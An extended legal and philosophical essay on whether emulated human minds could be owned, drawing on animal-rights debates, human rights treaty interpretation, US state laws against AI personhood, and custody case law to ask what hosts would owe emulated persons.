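The slave codes regulated owners for well over a century without ending ownership, and animal advocates have long argued over whether animal welfare law is doing the same. Welfarists accept that humans will use animals and try to limit the suffering. Abolitionists hold that a being with rights cannot be property, however well its owner treats it. Anyone drafting a law on emulations would need to know which aim it served, because abolitionists may see a setback in a code that welfarists consider progress.

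### Welfarists and abolitionists

Modern welfarism owes much to Jeremy Bentham, who held that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. But he thought people could kill them for food, because he believed animals do not anticipate their deaths. Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers and a leading abolitionist, argues in The Philosopher's *animals property and personhood* that most people, and most cruelty laws, still follow Bentham.

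Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), asks for more. Under his principle of equal consideration of interests, the same amount of pain counts equally whoever feels it. As *Animal Rights Theory and Utilitarianism* summarises the argument, people defend the way we treat animals by saying that they cannot talk or reason as we do. But some severely disabled humans cannot either, and nobody thinks this makes it acceptable to experiment on them. Only species is left to justify the difference, and Singer thinks favouring a species for its own sake is no better than favouring a race or a sex. As a utilitarian, however, he judges acts by their results and does not give animals rights that hold regardless of those results. On killing, he is closer to Bentham and thinks only rational, self-aware beings with a sense of their own future have a strong interest in going on living.

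Robert Garner, a politics professor at Leicester, defended regulation in a 2010 book that he and Francione wrote as a debate. In *Commentary #22*, Francione, who is not a neutral source on Garner, says Garner wants a right that protects animals from suffering but values their lives below human lives. He adds that Garner wavers over whether the right covers all suffering or only "unacceptable" suffering.

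Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) argues that treating a "subject of a life" as a resource wrongs it, even when the treatment is gentle and the benefits are large. By "subject of a life", Regan means roughly a being with desires, memories and a sense of its own future, whose life can go well or badly for it.

Francione thinks consciousness alone is enough for personhood. He gives the example of Fred, who has late-stage dementia and lives from one second to the next, enjoying every one. Francione holds that nobody may take Fred's organs, even though Fred has no plans for the future. He adds that if personhood required a longer view, any minimum number of seconds of memory and foresight would be arbitrary. This argument is weak because a category can lack an exact boundary and still exclude some cases, as "tall" does. The example of Fred is stronger, since most people would protect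 him whatever they thought about the boundary. Francione concludes that every conscious being has at least the right not to be property.

These writers disagree mostly about beings with little sense of the future, and an emulated person would not be such a being. If it is conscious, it would be a person by Singer's test and a subject of a life by Regan's. Regan and Francione would directly rule out owning it. A utilitarian would have to show that ownership does more harm than good, which is not difficult because a host could get the same accounts done under a contract that the emulation was free to end. Francione suggests that Bentham may have opposed slavery because a slave's interests always count for less than the owner's. Anyone who still wanted to permit ownership would have to deny that emulations feel anything or explain why having a biological body matters when skin colour does not.

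If emulations could no longer be owned, the computers they run on would still be somebody's property, just as a landlord owns a house but not its tenants. The law should not simply make an emulation the owner of its own files, because it could then pledge them for a loan, as people do with cars, and lose them to a creditor. It would be safer to treat a running emulation as the law treats a living human body, which no creditor can seize. Under the same rule, an emulation that copied itself to do its chores would not own the copy.

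### Why ownership might empty welfare law

Nearly everybody agrees that it is wrong to make animals suffer unnecessarily. Francione points out that most people have no need to eat meat. The principle still does not end most farming, because the law lets owners use their property and prohibits only suffering that is unnecessary for that use. A farmer may not beat a pig for fun, for example, but may do whatever is needed to produce pork.

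Industry custom then largely decides what is required. Francione's legal explanation is that cruelty is a crime, so people must be able to know in advance what counts as cruel, and they can learn this from the normal practice of their trade. Custom tends to follow cost. Slaughterhouses must stun large animals before hanging them up, but stunning also keeps a cow from thrashing upside down, which injures workers and damages the meat. Francione argues that welfare law mostly stops owners from wasting their property.

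This claim is too strong for some countries, since Britain's welfare law ended foie gras production there. Francione replies that the differences between countries are small, and that much stronger rules would have to put animals' interests above property rights, which most legal systems strongly protect.

His argument may apply even better to emulations. The first hosts would set the customs of a new industry. If they all reset their workers every evening, this would be normal practice.

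Welfarists answer that reformers only ever promised to reduce suffering. *beneficence and justice* (2008), a reply to Francione, argues that campaigners want to reduce suffering simply because it is bad, so it is unfair to call a slaughter law a failure because people still slaughter animals. Campaigners who cannot free animals do not violate the animals' rights by making workers treat them somewhat better. A paper summarised in Faunalytics' *Abolitionism And Welfarism* adds that abolitionists who think reforms increase suffering in the long run have to prove it. It also notes that they could drop this claim, because an animal remains property whether or not a reform helps it.

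A drafter who accepts that nobody should own an emulated person may still not know whether to support a welfare act in the meantime, because that depends on whether reforms delay the abolition of ownership.

### What happens after a reform

Abolitionists fear that welfare reforms make people complacent, and criminal law may offer a precedent. Some scholars argue that regulating the death penalty made American jurors more willing to impose it, because the safeguards eased their sense of responsibility. Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022), in *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms*, mention this argument and test for a similar effect in farming. They randomly assigned 1,520 American adults to read about companies' promises to buy only cage-free eggs, about battery cages, or about traffic jams, then measured their opposition to animal farming on a seven-point scale.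 Compared with the traffic article, the one on cages raised opposition by 0.23 points. The one on reforms raised it by 0.14, which could be chance, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.35. A large complacency effect is therefore unlikely, at least from reading one article once. The result also does not confirm reformers' hope that good news builds opposition.

Evidence from shops is just as mixed. Harris and colleagues cite a study of supermarket sales around San Francisco, which found that coverage of Proposition 2, California's ballot measure against battery cages, probably increased demand for cage-free and organic eggs and reduced demand for other eggs. Welfarists can point to this change, but abolitionists can reply that people were still buying eggs. Faunalytics' *The Role Of Humanewashing In Grocery Stores* describes an experiment in which offering products with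 the undefined label "Humanely Raised" did not change how many animal products people bought, though only 9 per cent knew that the label was effectively meaningless.

Bruers (2025), in *Animal-welfare-labelled meat is not a stepping stone to animal-free diets*, asks whether reform could trap a society halfway. The model has three states, in which nearly everyone eats ordinary meat, welfare-certified meat, or no meat. Certified meat is a stepping stone if people would not go straight from ordinary meat to none, but would switch to certified meat while others still ate ordinary meat, and would then give up meat while others still ate certified meat. If they would not take that last step, the society stays with certified meat.

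*Animal welfare certified meat is not a stepping stone*, an earlier write-up, reports an online survey in Flanders in January 2023. In one group, 117 meat eaters rated how much they would like each diet, from 0 to 100, given what everyone else ate. If everyone ate certified meat, they rated eating it at 67 and going vegetarian at about 52, so certified meat looked like a trap that would keep people from going vegetarian. They also rated a world where everybody was vegetarian (63) above one where everybody ate ordinary meat (57), although that gap could be chance. If a welfare act created a permanent trap, the delay in the delay calculation would be unlimited, and no act that left some of the harm in place would be worth passing. But the respondents were imagining certified meat that Belgian shops did not yet sell, and Bruers calls the evidence that labels backfire "very weak and mixed".

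Welfare laws have sometimes helped end a use of animals and sometimes served as an alternative to ending it. In the 1990s, Sweden required fur farmers to let foxes behave naturally, which made fox farming unprofitable and ended it. Animal welfare law in Europe began with campaigns against cruelty that did not oppose using animals, and several of the same countries later banned fur farms outright. The European Commission, however, seems ready to use welfare rules as a substitute for a ban. A leaked draft, reported in *European Commission delays proposal on fur ban amid Ombudsman inquiry on transparency* (Apelblat, 2026), responds to a petition of over 1.5 million signatures for an EU-wide ban by favouring welfare rules for each species, citing the cost to the regions that still produce fur. The industry also has its own welfare label, WelFur, and Euractiv's *L'industrie de la fourrure se fracture*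 describes producers fighting over it.

Bulgaria's parliament banned fur farming in November 2026 with the votes of all 173 members who took part. The country's last fur farm had closed in early 2025, so nobody stood to lose a business (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026, *Bulgaria Votes to Ban Fur Farming*). This suggests that a good time to prohibit the ownership of emulated persons is before any company depends on it.

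If a welfare act set a date for reconsidering personhood, the date could slip. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban on cages for several kinds of farmed animal by the end of 2023, and it did not. The General Court of the European Union held on 25 November, in *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-151/24* (2026), that the Commission must set a new timeline. That duty lasts only while the Commission still intends to act. Current plans cover hens, broiler chickens and pigs but not ducks or rabbits, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026). A deadline for emulations would need a consequence, such as a rule that once it passed, hosts could not start new emulations until the legislature had voted.

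### Should anyone create them at all?

Francione wants more than an end to ownership. In Animal Freedom's *Francione on the State of the U.S. Animal Rights Movement*, he says that recognising animals' right not to be property would mean no longer bringing domestic animals into existence. He has little interest in whether a cow could sue a farmer: "I am interested in why we have the cow in the first place." *Zoopolitan Citizenship* (2014) explains that abolitionists think humans will inevitably exploit domesticated animals, which cannot live without us. They therefore think the just outcome is to care for the living animals and let the species die out humanely.

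This demand is persuasive before the first human emulation runs. No emulation yet exists who could object to waiting, and a law that still treated emulations as property would make exploitation very likely. The public might also support a ban. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) cites surveys of Americans from 2021 to 2023, in which 69 per cent supported banning the development of sentient AI and 38 per cent supported legal rights for it. The questions were about AI in general, but a legislature that applied these opinions to emulations would ban them without giving them any rights. An emulation made illegally would then be a person whom no law protected.

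A permanent ban is harder to defend, because an emulated person would not be dependent in the way a dog is. A dog will never manage its own affairs, but an emulated person could, even though it would depend on machines as a patient depends on a ventilator. It could buy the machines or rent them from a host it was free to leave. Emulated persons could also speak for themselves. One might want a copy of itself as insurance against an accident, or to follow a second career, and would probably be angry to hear that its kind should die out for its own protection.

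An emulation's wish to be copied does not settle the matter, because copying creates another person. The closest human freedom is having children, which most countries leave to the parents. But an emulation could make a thousand adult copies in an afternoon, and each would need hardware to run on. A law could reasonably require anyone who makes a copy to secure computing time for it first. Officials would also need to check where the wish came from. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that developers could train AI systems to express a preference for servitude, and a host that wanted more workers could similarly edit an emulation to want to be copied.

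The philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose ending the ownership of domesticated animals without ending the species. Bailey calls the theory in their book *Zoopolis* (2011) "without a doubt an abolitionist theory", but it lets people and domesticated animals go on living together. *Citizenship* (2014) quotes their argument that these animals should be citizens because they already live among us under human government and domestication made them dependent on our care. On this view, we owe them membership, representation and a part in a shared cooperative scheme, as well as basic rights to life and liberty.

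Membership in a community would give emulations some claim to its help, which a ban on ownership alone would not. A host could comply with such a ban by pausing all its emulations and abandoning them, because a right not to be property does not oblige anyone to supply electricity. Emulated persons would also fit the membership model better than dogs do, because they could represent themselves. An emulated bookkeeper who liked the work could continue it as a participant with a share in the proceeds.

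The model fits emulations less well where it depends on place. Donaldson and Kymlicka's *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), a reply to Alasdair Cochrane and Oscar Horta, defends membership in bounded communities against cosmopolitan views that give borders little moral weight. Unlike a cow, an emulation could run in Ireland one day and Singapore the next. The nationality of the person emulated would be a sensible starting point, since the emulation would remember living in that country. But its protection from being owned should not depend on any country accepting it as a member.

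### Companies as a precedent

Companies are already artificial legal persons, but they got their rights in a way that digital minds mostly cannot copy. Adam Winkler's history *We the Corporations* shows that the US Supreme Court has seldom relied on the idea that a company is a person, and has more often treated it as an association that may assert its members' rights. In *Citizens United* (2010), for example, the court struck down limits on corporate political spending because they penalised citizens for choosing to associate as a company. An artificial mind has no shareholders whose rights it could assert. If a legislature made it a legal person merely so that people could sue it, that status would not by itself protect it from cruelty.

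Animals are a better precedent in this respect because at least some of the laws protecting them exist for the animals' own sake. They are a worse precedent in that these laws have mostly provided for their care without giving them legal standing to claim it.

Emulations are a partial exception to the point about members, because each one is copied from a human being with rights. An emulation might therefore try to rely on its original's rights, but those rights would serve the original's interests. Just as shareholders can vote to dissolve their company, the original could agree to the emulation's deletion. If the original were dead, few rights would remain for the emulation to rely on.

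Hosts would probably be companies, and could assert their shareholders' property rights against a law that freed their emulations. One respondent to Caviola and Saad doubted that people would give AI systems rights unless people benefited, and a host that had paid for its workers would expect to lose by freeing them. When Britain abolished slavery in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million for the owners and nothing for the people they had owned. A legislature that banned ownership before anyone owned an emulation would have no owners to compensate.

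## Do human rights treaties cover a person without a biological body?

If existing human rights treaties already cover emulated persons, nobody has to persuade a legislature to free them. Most states have agreed by treaty to prohibit slavery, torture and arbitrary detention, and a host that sold, reset or confined an emulated person would probably be doing something those states must prevent. But the treaties may protect only biological humans, so a court would first have to decide whether they cover emulated persons.

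A court would start with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main source of rules on interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, it must read a treaty in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. It must also consider any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, including agreement shown by their practice. Article 32 lets it consult the records of the negotiations to confirm its reading, or to find the meaning if the text is obscure or would lead to an absurd result.

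### The wording

Four texts matter most, and their drafters described the beneficiaries differently:

- *Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948).* The preamble contains the phrase "all members of the human family", and Article 1 begins "All human beings are born free and equal". The Declaration is not a treaty, but the drafters of later treaties borrowed much of its wording.
- *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966).* The preamble repeats "human family". Article 6 gives the right to life to "every human being", while most other articles use "everyone" or "no one". Article 16 entitles everyone to recognition as a person before the law.
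- *European Convention on Human Rights (1950).* States must secure its rights to "everyone within their jurisdiction".
- *American Convention on Human Rights (1969).* The rights belong to every "person", and Article 1(2) defines a person as "every human being".

None of the four defines "human". Tzimas (2025), in *Legal anthropocentrism at crossroads*, attributes this to a shared assumption that we recognise a human being when we see one.

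The European wording would be the easiest for an emulation to satisfy. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990) that the right of "everyone" to freedom of expression extends to companies, so the word cannot mean only living members of *Homo sapiens*. The American wording would be the hardest to satisfy, because it requires an emulation to be a human being. Under the Covenant, an emulation might have the right to a fair trial, which belongs to "everyone", but no right to life. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted that result, since the preamble derives all the rights from the dignity of the human person.

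### The case for coverage

The Declaration's first article also describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience", and an emulated person would have both. But newborn babies and people with advanced dementia hold every human right whether or not they can reason. Reason may be enough to bring somebody under a treaty, but a court should never exclude a human for lacking it. *Legal Status of the Posthuman* (Kregul, 2026) describes two strategies for the law. One widens the concept of "human" to include technologically altered people who keep a core of identity and rational autonomy. The other drops the species requirement and makes legal personality depend on cognitive and moral competence. Kregul considers the wider concept safer for now and thinks competence could be more just in the long run. But if competence replaced species, the least competent humans would lose protection.

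Another argument rests on continuity with the original person. The bookkeeper had human rights the day before her scan, and the Declaration calls those rights inalienable, so if she survived the scan, she could not have lost them by losing her body. Tzimas accepts that somebody with a prosthetic hand stays the same person, and treats gradually replacing parts of the brain as fundamentally different from uploading. An opponent who grants this has to explain why replacing a brain piece by piece preserves a human being and replacing it all at once does not.

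Human rights treaties could cover emulations even though their drafters never thought of them. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice considered a convention that banned night work for women in industry. The negotiators had mainly had manual workers in mind, but the court held that the convention also covered women in supervisory posts, because its words were wide enough. *How far can you go?* (Shany, 2025), a study of how far judges may stretch human rights treaties to fit digital technology, gives examples of courts going further and changing what a right contains. Courts have interpreted the right to life as banning the return of people to certain dangers, and the right to privacy at home as protecting against air pollution. The European Court calls the Convention a "living instrument". In *Christine Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002), a case about a transgender woman who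 could not marry her male partner, it refused to assume that "men and women" in the article on marriage must still have a purely biological meaning. An advocate for emulations would ask the court to read "human" in the same way.

These cases are less helpful than they look because the judges expanded the rights of people, including Goodwin, whom everyone agreed were human. Courts have much less experience expanding the group that holds those rights.

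The purpose of the treaties also favours coverage. States wrote them to protect people from those with power over them, and hardly anybody would be more exposed to such power than a person whose host can edit her. Excluding emulated persons would deny the protection of the ban on torture to beings who can dread torture and beg for it to stop. On its own, this argument would also extend the treaties to pigs, which suffer too but which no state meant to cover. It is stronger as a reason to choose the wider meaning where the treaties' words allow two.

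### The case against

It is doubtful that "human being" can be read to include an emulation. Almost anyone counting the human beings in a room would leave out a laptop, even if it could hold a conversation. The 1932 ruling does not resolve this doubt, because "women" plainly included women who were managers.

According to Shany, a treaty gets its meaning from the language the states agreed on, the drafters' common intention, and the parties' legitimate expectations about what it will require of them. All three currently weigh against covering an emulation. The language suggests that the treaties protect members of the human species. The drafters were responding to what governments had done to living people in the Second World War. No state expects to owe treaty duties to a program, though that could change.

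Treaties bind states because the states consented to them, so a government might reasonably object that it never agreed to guarantee hearings, social security and a vote to beings whose number could double in an afternoon. The International Court of Justice set out a limit on interpretation in 1966: "Rights cannot be presumed to exist merely because it might seem desirable". The judgment is notorious because the court used this reasoning to dismiss a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought over apartheid in what is now Namibia. Still, if judges ignore the limit, states may stop complying with their rulings. Shany notes that governments may put up with an interpretation they dislike but reject one they consider illegitimate.

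Tzimas objects more fundamentally that human rights law depends on a clear line between humans and everything else, on humans being the product of natural selection rather than design by other people, and on humans' superior intelligence. Uploading would blur the line, because we might be unable to tell whether a digitised human was the same person, a person at all, or an imitation. This worry is reasonable, and the dispute over Eon's virtual fly raised a similar uncertainty on a smaller scale. The other two conditions do little to exclude an emulated person. It would be exactly as intelligent as the original, and if nobody had edited it, its character would come from the original's genes and upbringing.

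### Olson's objection

The philosopher Eric Olson disputes the continuity argument. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, he argues that a human being cannot move to a computer, even if a computer could support a real person with a real mind.

Olson begins with the rule that a person survives copying only if there is a single copy, which would free the bookkeeper's 100 copies from her contract. He finds the rule arbitrary and points out that it gives an absurd result when the scan leaves the brain unharmed. Two people would then be psychologically continuous with the patient, the one on the table and the one in the computer. Under the rule, neither would be the patient, so a scan as gentle as an MRI would have ended her existence.

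Olson then imagines that two societies hold the same scan of Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before his death. The British society wants a replica to question, because it thinks Wittgenstein himself has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein back to attract tourists. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan. If that brings Wittgenstein back, nobody could make a mere replica of him, but Olson thinks there is plainly a difference between a person and a replica.

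Olson thinks both puzzles arise because we are material things, and a material thing lasts only if some of its matter does. We replace our atoms over the years, but never all at once. A telegraph can send a description of a shoe but not the shoe itself, and Olson thinks the same is true of a person. According to a post on the IEET website, Patrick Hopkins similarly complains that talk of "transferring" a mind misleads people before the argument starts.

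Some enthusiasts for uploading answer that a person is a pattern, which can exist first in a brain and then in a machine. Olson replies that patterns, unlike people, do not change. Chairs arranged in a circle can be rearranged into a square, but the circular pattern does not become a square one. He thinks the best defence of uploading is the theory that every object is made up of temporal parts, such as a person's childhood, and that any collection of parts forms an object. On that theory, there is an object made up of a woman until midnight and her computer afterwards. But that object would exist even if nobody had scanned her, so the upload itself would do surprisingly little.

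People who think psychological continuity is enough for survival will reject Olson's claim about matter, and no court is likely to settle the dispute. His case against continuity is still strong enough that a lawyer for an emulated person would be unwise to rely on continuity. Olson's case has less effect on the argument from reason and conscience. If he is right, the emulation is a new person with somebody else's memories, and treaties do not require anyone to have existed before. Newborn babies are new people too, though they are biologically human. Olson describes the person in the computer as perhaps human psychologically but not biologically, and whether treaties cover that person depends on which of these "human being" means.

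### When the original is still alive

Suppose the scan is harmless, so the bookkeeper goes home while the company starts her emulation. The continuity argument then fails for the emulation, because the woman who went home is obviously the bookkeeper. If protection depended on continuity, a host could escape human rights law by buying a scanner that spares the original. It is hard to believe that the emulation would gain the right not to be tortured only when she died, though a supporter of continuity might say that it became her at that point.

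The arguments from reason and purpose do not have this problem, because they apply to the emulation whether or not the original is alive and treat the two as separate people with separate rights. Evolving interpretation also avoids the problem if judges reinterpret "human" and do not rely on identity. The opposing arguments do not depend on whether the original is alive either. The emulation is not a human being on the ordinary meaning of the words, and on Olson's view it is a new person.

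The living original also has rights, which could conflict with the emulation's. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court held that the police had breached the right to private life by keeping the DNA profiles and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. A brain scan reveals far more than a fingerprint, so the bookkeeper could probably require the company to erase hers. If the law treated the emulation only as data about her, exercising her right to privacy would kill it. A judge who could treat the emulation as a person could order the company to delete the stored scan but leave the emulation running.

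### Embryos, companies, rivers and elephants

The closest European precedent is *Vo v. France* (2004), a case about an unborn child. A hospital in Lyon had confused two patients, and a doctor pierced the amniotic sac of a woman who had come for a check-up. She lost the pregnancy. The French courts held that the law of homicide did not apply, and she complained that France had failed to protect the right to life, which the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees to "everyone". The European Court declined to decide whether an unborn child was a person under the Convention. It found no European consensus on when life begins and left the question to each state, although it accepted that the embryo belongs to the human race and deserves some protection for the sake of human dignity. A first case about an emulation could easily end the same way, and the emulation's right to life would then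 depend on the country it was running in.

In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention, held that an embryo is not a person under the Convention before it implants in the womb. Costa Rica's constitutional judges had banned in vitro fertilisation to protect embryos. The Inter-American Court took into account that the Convention's negotiators in 1969 could not have considered embryos outside the body. It also noted that the drafters of the Universal Declaration had kept the word "born" to exclude the unborn. Emulations are not born either, but the drafters kept that word to settle an argument about pregnancy. The judgment establishes that human cells and DNA are not enough to make a person under the Convention, but leaves open whether a being without them could be one.

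In 2014, Panama asked the same court whether companies hold rights under the Convention. The court advised in 2016 that they do not, because Article 1(2) limits the Convention to human beings, though people may sometimes exercise their own rights through a company. This opinion is the most serious obstacle to covering emulations in the Americas. An emulated person could not avoid it as a shareholder can, because no biological human would be exercising rights through the emulation. The court did accept that indigenous communities hold rights as communities, but these consist of human beings.

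In its 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency, the court voted four to three to endorse recognising nature as a subject of rights, as a way to strengthen the protection of ecosystems. The opinion did not change the definition of a person, and a river still needs humans to speak for it. An emulation with the same status would, like an animal under a welfare code, depend on other people to complain on its behalf.

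In 2022, New York's highest court refused by five votes to two to free an elephant named Happy, reasoning that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. In January 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court ruled unanimously against five elephants in a Colorado Springs zoo, holding that an elephant is not a person however sophisticated its mind. These decisions concern domestic law, not treaties, but they count against any argument that relies on intelligence alone. An emulated person would have a better reply than an elephant, because it could bring the case itself and argue that the New York court's reasoning about human liberty extends to somebody who remembers being human.

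### State laws against AI personhood

By September 2026, members of 12 US state legislatures had introduced bills against legal status for AI, and four states had enacted such bills, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The first, in Idaho, was mostly a reaction to campaigns for animals and nature. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) quotes its sponsor's warnings about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owns itself, and brothels staffed by robots. Later sponsors have had AI products in mind. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who wanted AI systems to hold office. None of these reasons concerns the emulation of a dead person's brain, but the Tennessee bill's wording might well cover one.

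| State | Position in late 2026 | Would it catch an emulated person? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022: nobody may grant personhood to AI or inanimate objects | Probably, though the section does not define AI |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023: defines "person" for reading the state's code | Less clear, since it does not forbid recognising new persons |
| Utah | Law since 2024: no government body may grant or recognise personhood in AI | Probably |
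| Tennessee | Law since April 2026: "person" excludes AI, software programs, hardware and any machine | Almost certainly |
| Ohio | Bill only: AI includes software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" | Almost certainly, if passed |

AI Frontiers counts all four laws as bans, but Liebman notes that North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition before passing its bill. The other three differ in how much room they leave for argument. Idaho Statutes' *Personhood Status* (2026) preserves the status of companies that the state recognised before July 2022, but does not define artificial intelligence. A lawyer could argue that an emulated bookkeeper is not artificial intelligence because her intelligence is a woman's and nobody designed it, though a judge might answer that she is now an inanimate object.

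Tennessee's law is much harder to get round. The enacted summary on FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, lists algorithms, software programs and machines of any type. The only argument left would be that an emulated person *runs on* a program without *being* one, as a living person is arguably more than a brain. Even that argument would have failed against the bill as first introduced, which would have defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*. The definition in Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also cover an emulation. Although researchers distinguish emulating a brain from simulating one, anything that thinks as a human does can at least simulate human thinking.

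Liebman argues that these laws fit badly with legal theory. On what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is whatever holds legal rights or duties, so nothing about AI or animals rules them out. The legislators also let companies remain legal persons, so being human matters mainly when the entity is not a company. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that in Utah killing a foetus outside a permitted abortion counts as homicide. Utah therefore protects a foetus as it would a person, although it has no memories, but denies personhood to an emulation that has a lifetime of human memories and no human cells.

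A state law cannot release the United States from a treaty, because under international law no country can use its own legislation to excuse a breach. But the treaties would not help the bookkeeper much in Nashville. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it declared that the main articles would not be directly enforceable in its courts, and it has never ratified the American Convention. The state laws are also weak evidence of how the world understands "human being", since practice counts under the Vienna Convention only if it shows that the parties agree.

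*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found that many of the bills share almost identical text and met almost no organised opposition, so other states may copy the problem. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) proposes that the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that they be reviewed if the National Academies report a material change in the science. AI Frontiers prefers narrow bans, such as one on AI voting. None of the sponsors' stated worries involves emulations, so the easiest fix would be to add a sentence exempting any model of a particular human being's brain.

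### Four routes to coverage

A court could reinterpret an existing treaty without new negotiations, and one emulation's victory in Strasbourg would influence the law in all 46 member states of the Council of Europe. But the first claimant might lose, as the elephants did, and set a bad precedent. An emulation also cannot lodge a claim if its host has paused it or cut it off from the outside world. Under the American Convention, judges would have to overcome the definition of "person", which they applied strictly to companies in 2016.

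States could instead add a protocol, a short supplementary treaty, stating that "everyone" and "human being" include emulated persons. This would remove the doubt with the states' consent. But every party would have to ratify a protocol that amended the European Convention itself. Protocol 15, which made a few modest changes, opened for signature in 2013 and took effect in 2021. An optional protocol could start sooner but would bind only the countries that joined, and hosts could move their emulations to countries that had not joined.

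A new treaty could deal with matters that would not fit in a protocol, such as copies, scans and living originals. Tzimas calls for a treaty on human enhancement technologies, but a treaty based on Tzimas's principles would probably forbid uploading. The disability convention took about four years to negotiate, even though no negotiator disputed that disabled people were human. Shany also reports a worry that asking for a new human rights treaty can look like an admission that the existing ones do not apply. Campaigners could reduce this risk by having the preamble describe the treaty as confirming rights that emulated persons already have.

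A national statute is the quickest way to protect an uploaded mind. In *Analysis of Arnim Zola's Mind Upload into a Computer*, Kanpai, Prabhananda and colleagues (2025) consider a Marvel villain who lives on as a computer. They conclude that an uploaded mind has no human rights under present law, but that a legislature could make it a legal person without disturbing the legal order, just as Thai law already recognises companies and, in some circumstances, unborn children. Human rights treaties set a minimum and do not stop a state from protecting more beings than they require. However, a statute is easy to repeal and applies only in the country that passes it. Still, if enough countries passed one, their practice would become evidence of what "human being" now means and make it much easier for a court to reinterpret the treaties. It would therefore make sense to start with national statutes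 and seek a treaty protocol once several countries had them.

The wording of those statutes would affect which treaty rights emulations gained. The property article in the European Convention's first protocol protects "every natural or legal person". A country that made emulations legal persons, as companies are, could immediately give them that protection and the other rights companies have. But nobody has had to decide whether a company can feel pain, so the emulated bookkeeper might be able to sue over her bank account years before any court let her sue over torture. To prevent that, the statute would have to make her a natural person.

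## What does a host owe a person who lives on its machines?

An emulated bookkeeper whom the law recognised as a natural person could sue a host that tortured her. She would still need the host to supply electricity, repairs and a connection to the outside world, and a ban on torture doesn't require anyone to supply them. The US Constitution, for example, gives people no general right to food or a doctor at public expense. Prisoners are an exception because, as American judges have explained, whoever takes away a person's ability to look after herself has to do it for her.

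### People in custody

J. W. Gamble, a prisoner in Texas, hurt his back in 1973 when a bale of cotton fell on him. By his own account, medical staff saw him 17 times in three months and gave him painkillers and muscle relaxants. When he said he was in too much pain to work, the prison eventually put him in solitary confinement, where he waited nearly twelve hours for anyone to examine his chest pains. When the pains returned after he left solitary, guards twice refused to let him see a doctor. In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that staff who show "deliberate indifference" to a prisoner's serious medical needs inflict cruel and unusual punishment. Unlike a free man, a prisoner can't find another doctor. Gamble still lost his claim against the chief prison doctor, because failing to order an X-ray was at most malpractice.

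Six years later, the US Supreme Court's *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982) applied similar reasoning to a man who had committed no crime. Nicholas Romeo was 33, could not speak, and had the mental capacity of an 18-month-old. After his father died, his mother could not manage him alone, and a court committed him to Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania state institution. His mother counted at least 63 injuries there in a little over two years. The justices reasoned that if a state may not keep convicts in unsafe conditions, it may not keep Romeo in them either, since it had no right to punish him. Pennsylvania accepted that it owed him food, shelter, clothing and medical care. The court added reasonable safety, freedom from unnecessary restraint, and the training he needed for both.

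The US Supreme Court's decision in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989) shows the limits of the rule. A Wisconsin social worker repeatedly noted suspicious injuries on a small boy, Joshua DeShaney, but left him with his father, who eventually beat him, causing permanent brain damage. The court held by six votes to three that the county had not violated the Constitution. The county's duty to protect somebody came from "the limitation which it has imposed on his freedom to act", and Joshua had been in his father's custody, not the county's. Neither knowing about the danger nor offering to help created a constitutional duty, though the majority accepted that an offer of help might create a duty under Wisconsin negligence law.

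Justice William Brennan, who dissented, pointed out that Romeo had been unable to look after himself long before Pennsylvania took him in. He argued that confinement mattered because it separated Romeo from other people who might have helped. This explanation fits an emulation better than the majority's. No emulation has ever been able to feed itself, so a host does not take that ability away. But a host that holds the only running instance and controls its messages has cut it off from every other source of help. A host that started the emulation also created its needs, whereas Pennsylvania did not create Romeo's.

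### Patients who agreed to be there

A host might object that its emulation came willingly and is not detained. European courts have considered a similar objection in cases about psychiatric patients. The European Court of Human Rights reads the right to life as requiring states to regulate hospitals, "whether private or public" (*Fernandes De Oliveira v Portugal*). Authorities must also take reasonable steps to protect a particular person when they know, or should know, of a real and immediate risk to that person's life.

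Melanie Rabone, aged 24, entered an English psychiatric ward voluntarily in April 2005 after a suicide attempt. Staff had noted that doctors should assess her for compulsory detention if she tried to leave. The hospital let her go home for two days despite her parents' concerns, and she killed herself the day after she left. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that the hospital had owed her a duty to protect her life, although she was not detained. *Case Comment* (Sjøvoll, 2012) lists the factors that Lord Dyson thought relevant: the hospital had assumed responsibility for her, she was vulnerable, and the risk was exceptional. Lord Dyson added that the difference between voluntary and detained patients "should not be exaggerated", since some voluntary patients agree to stay only because they fear being detained if they refuse.

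An emulation that agreed to live on a host's machines could be in much the same position, particularly if it expected the host to pause it for trying to leave. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Protecting the vulnerable*, though, courts will not interpret the duty in a way that imposes an impossible or disproportionate burden. A small host would have to prepare for ordinary power cuts, but would not have to keep running through every one.

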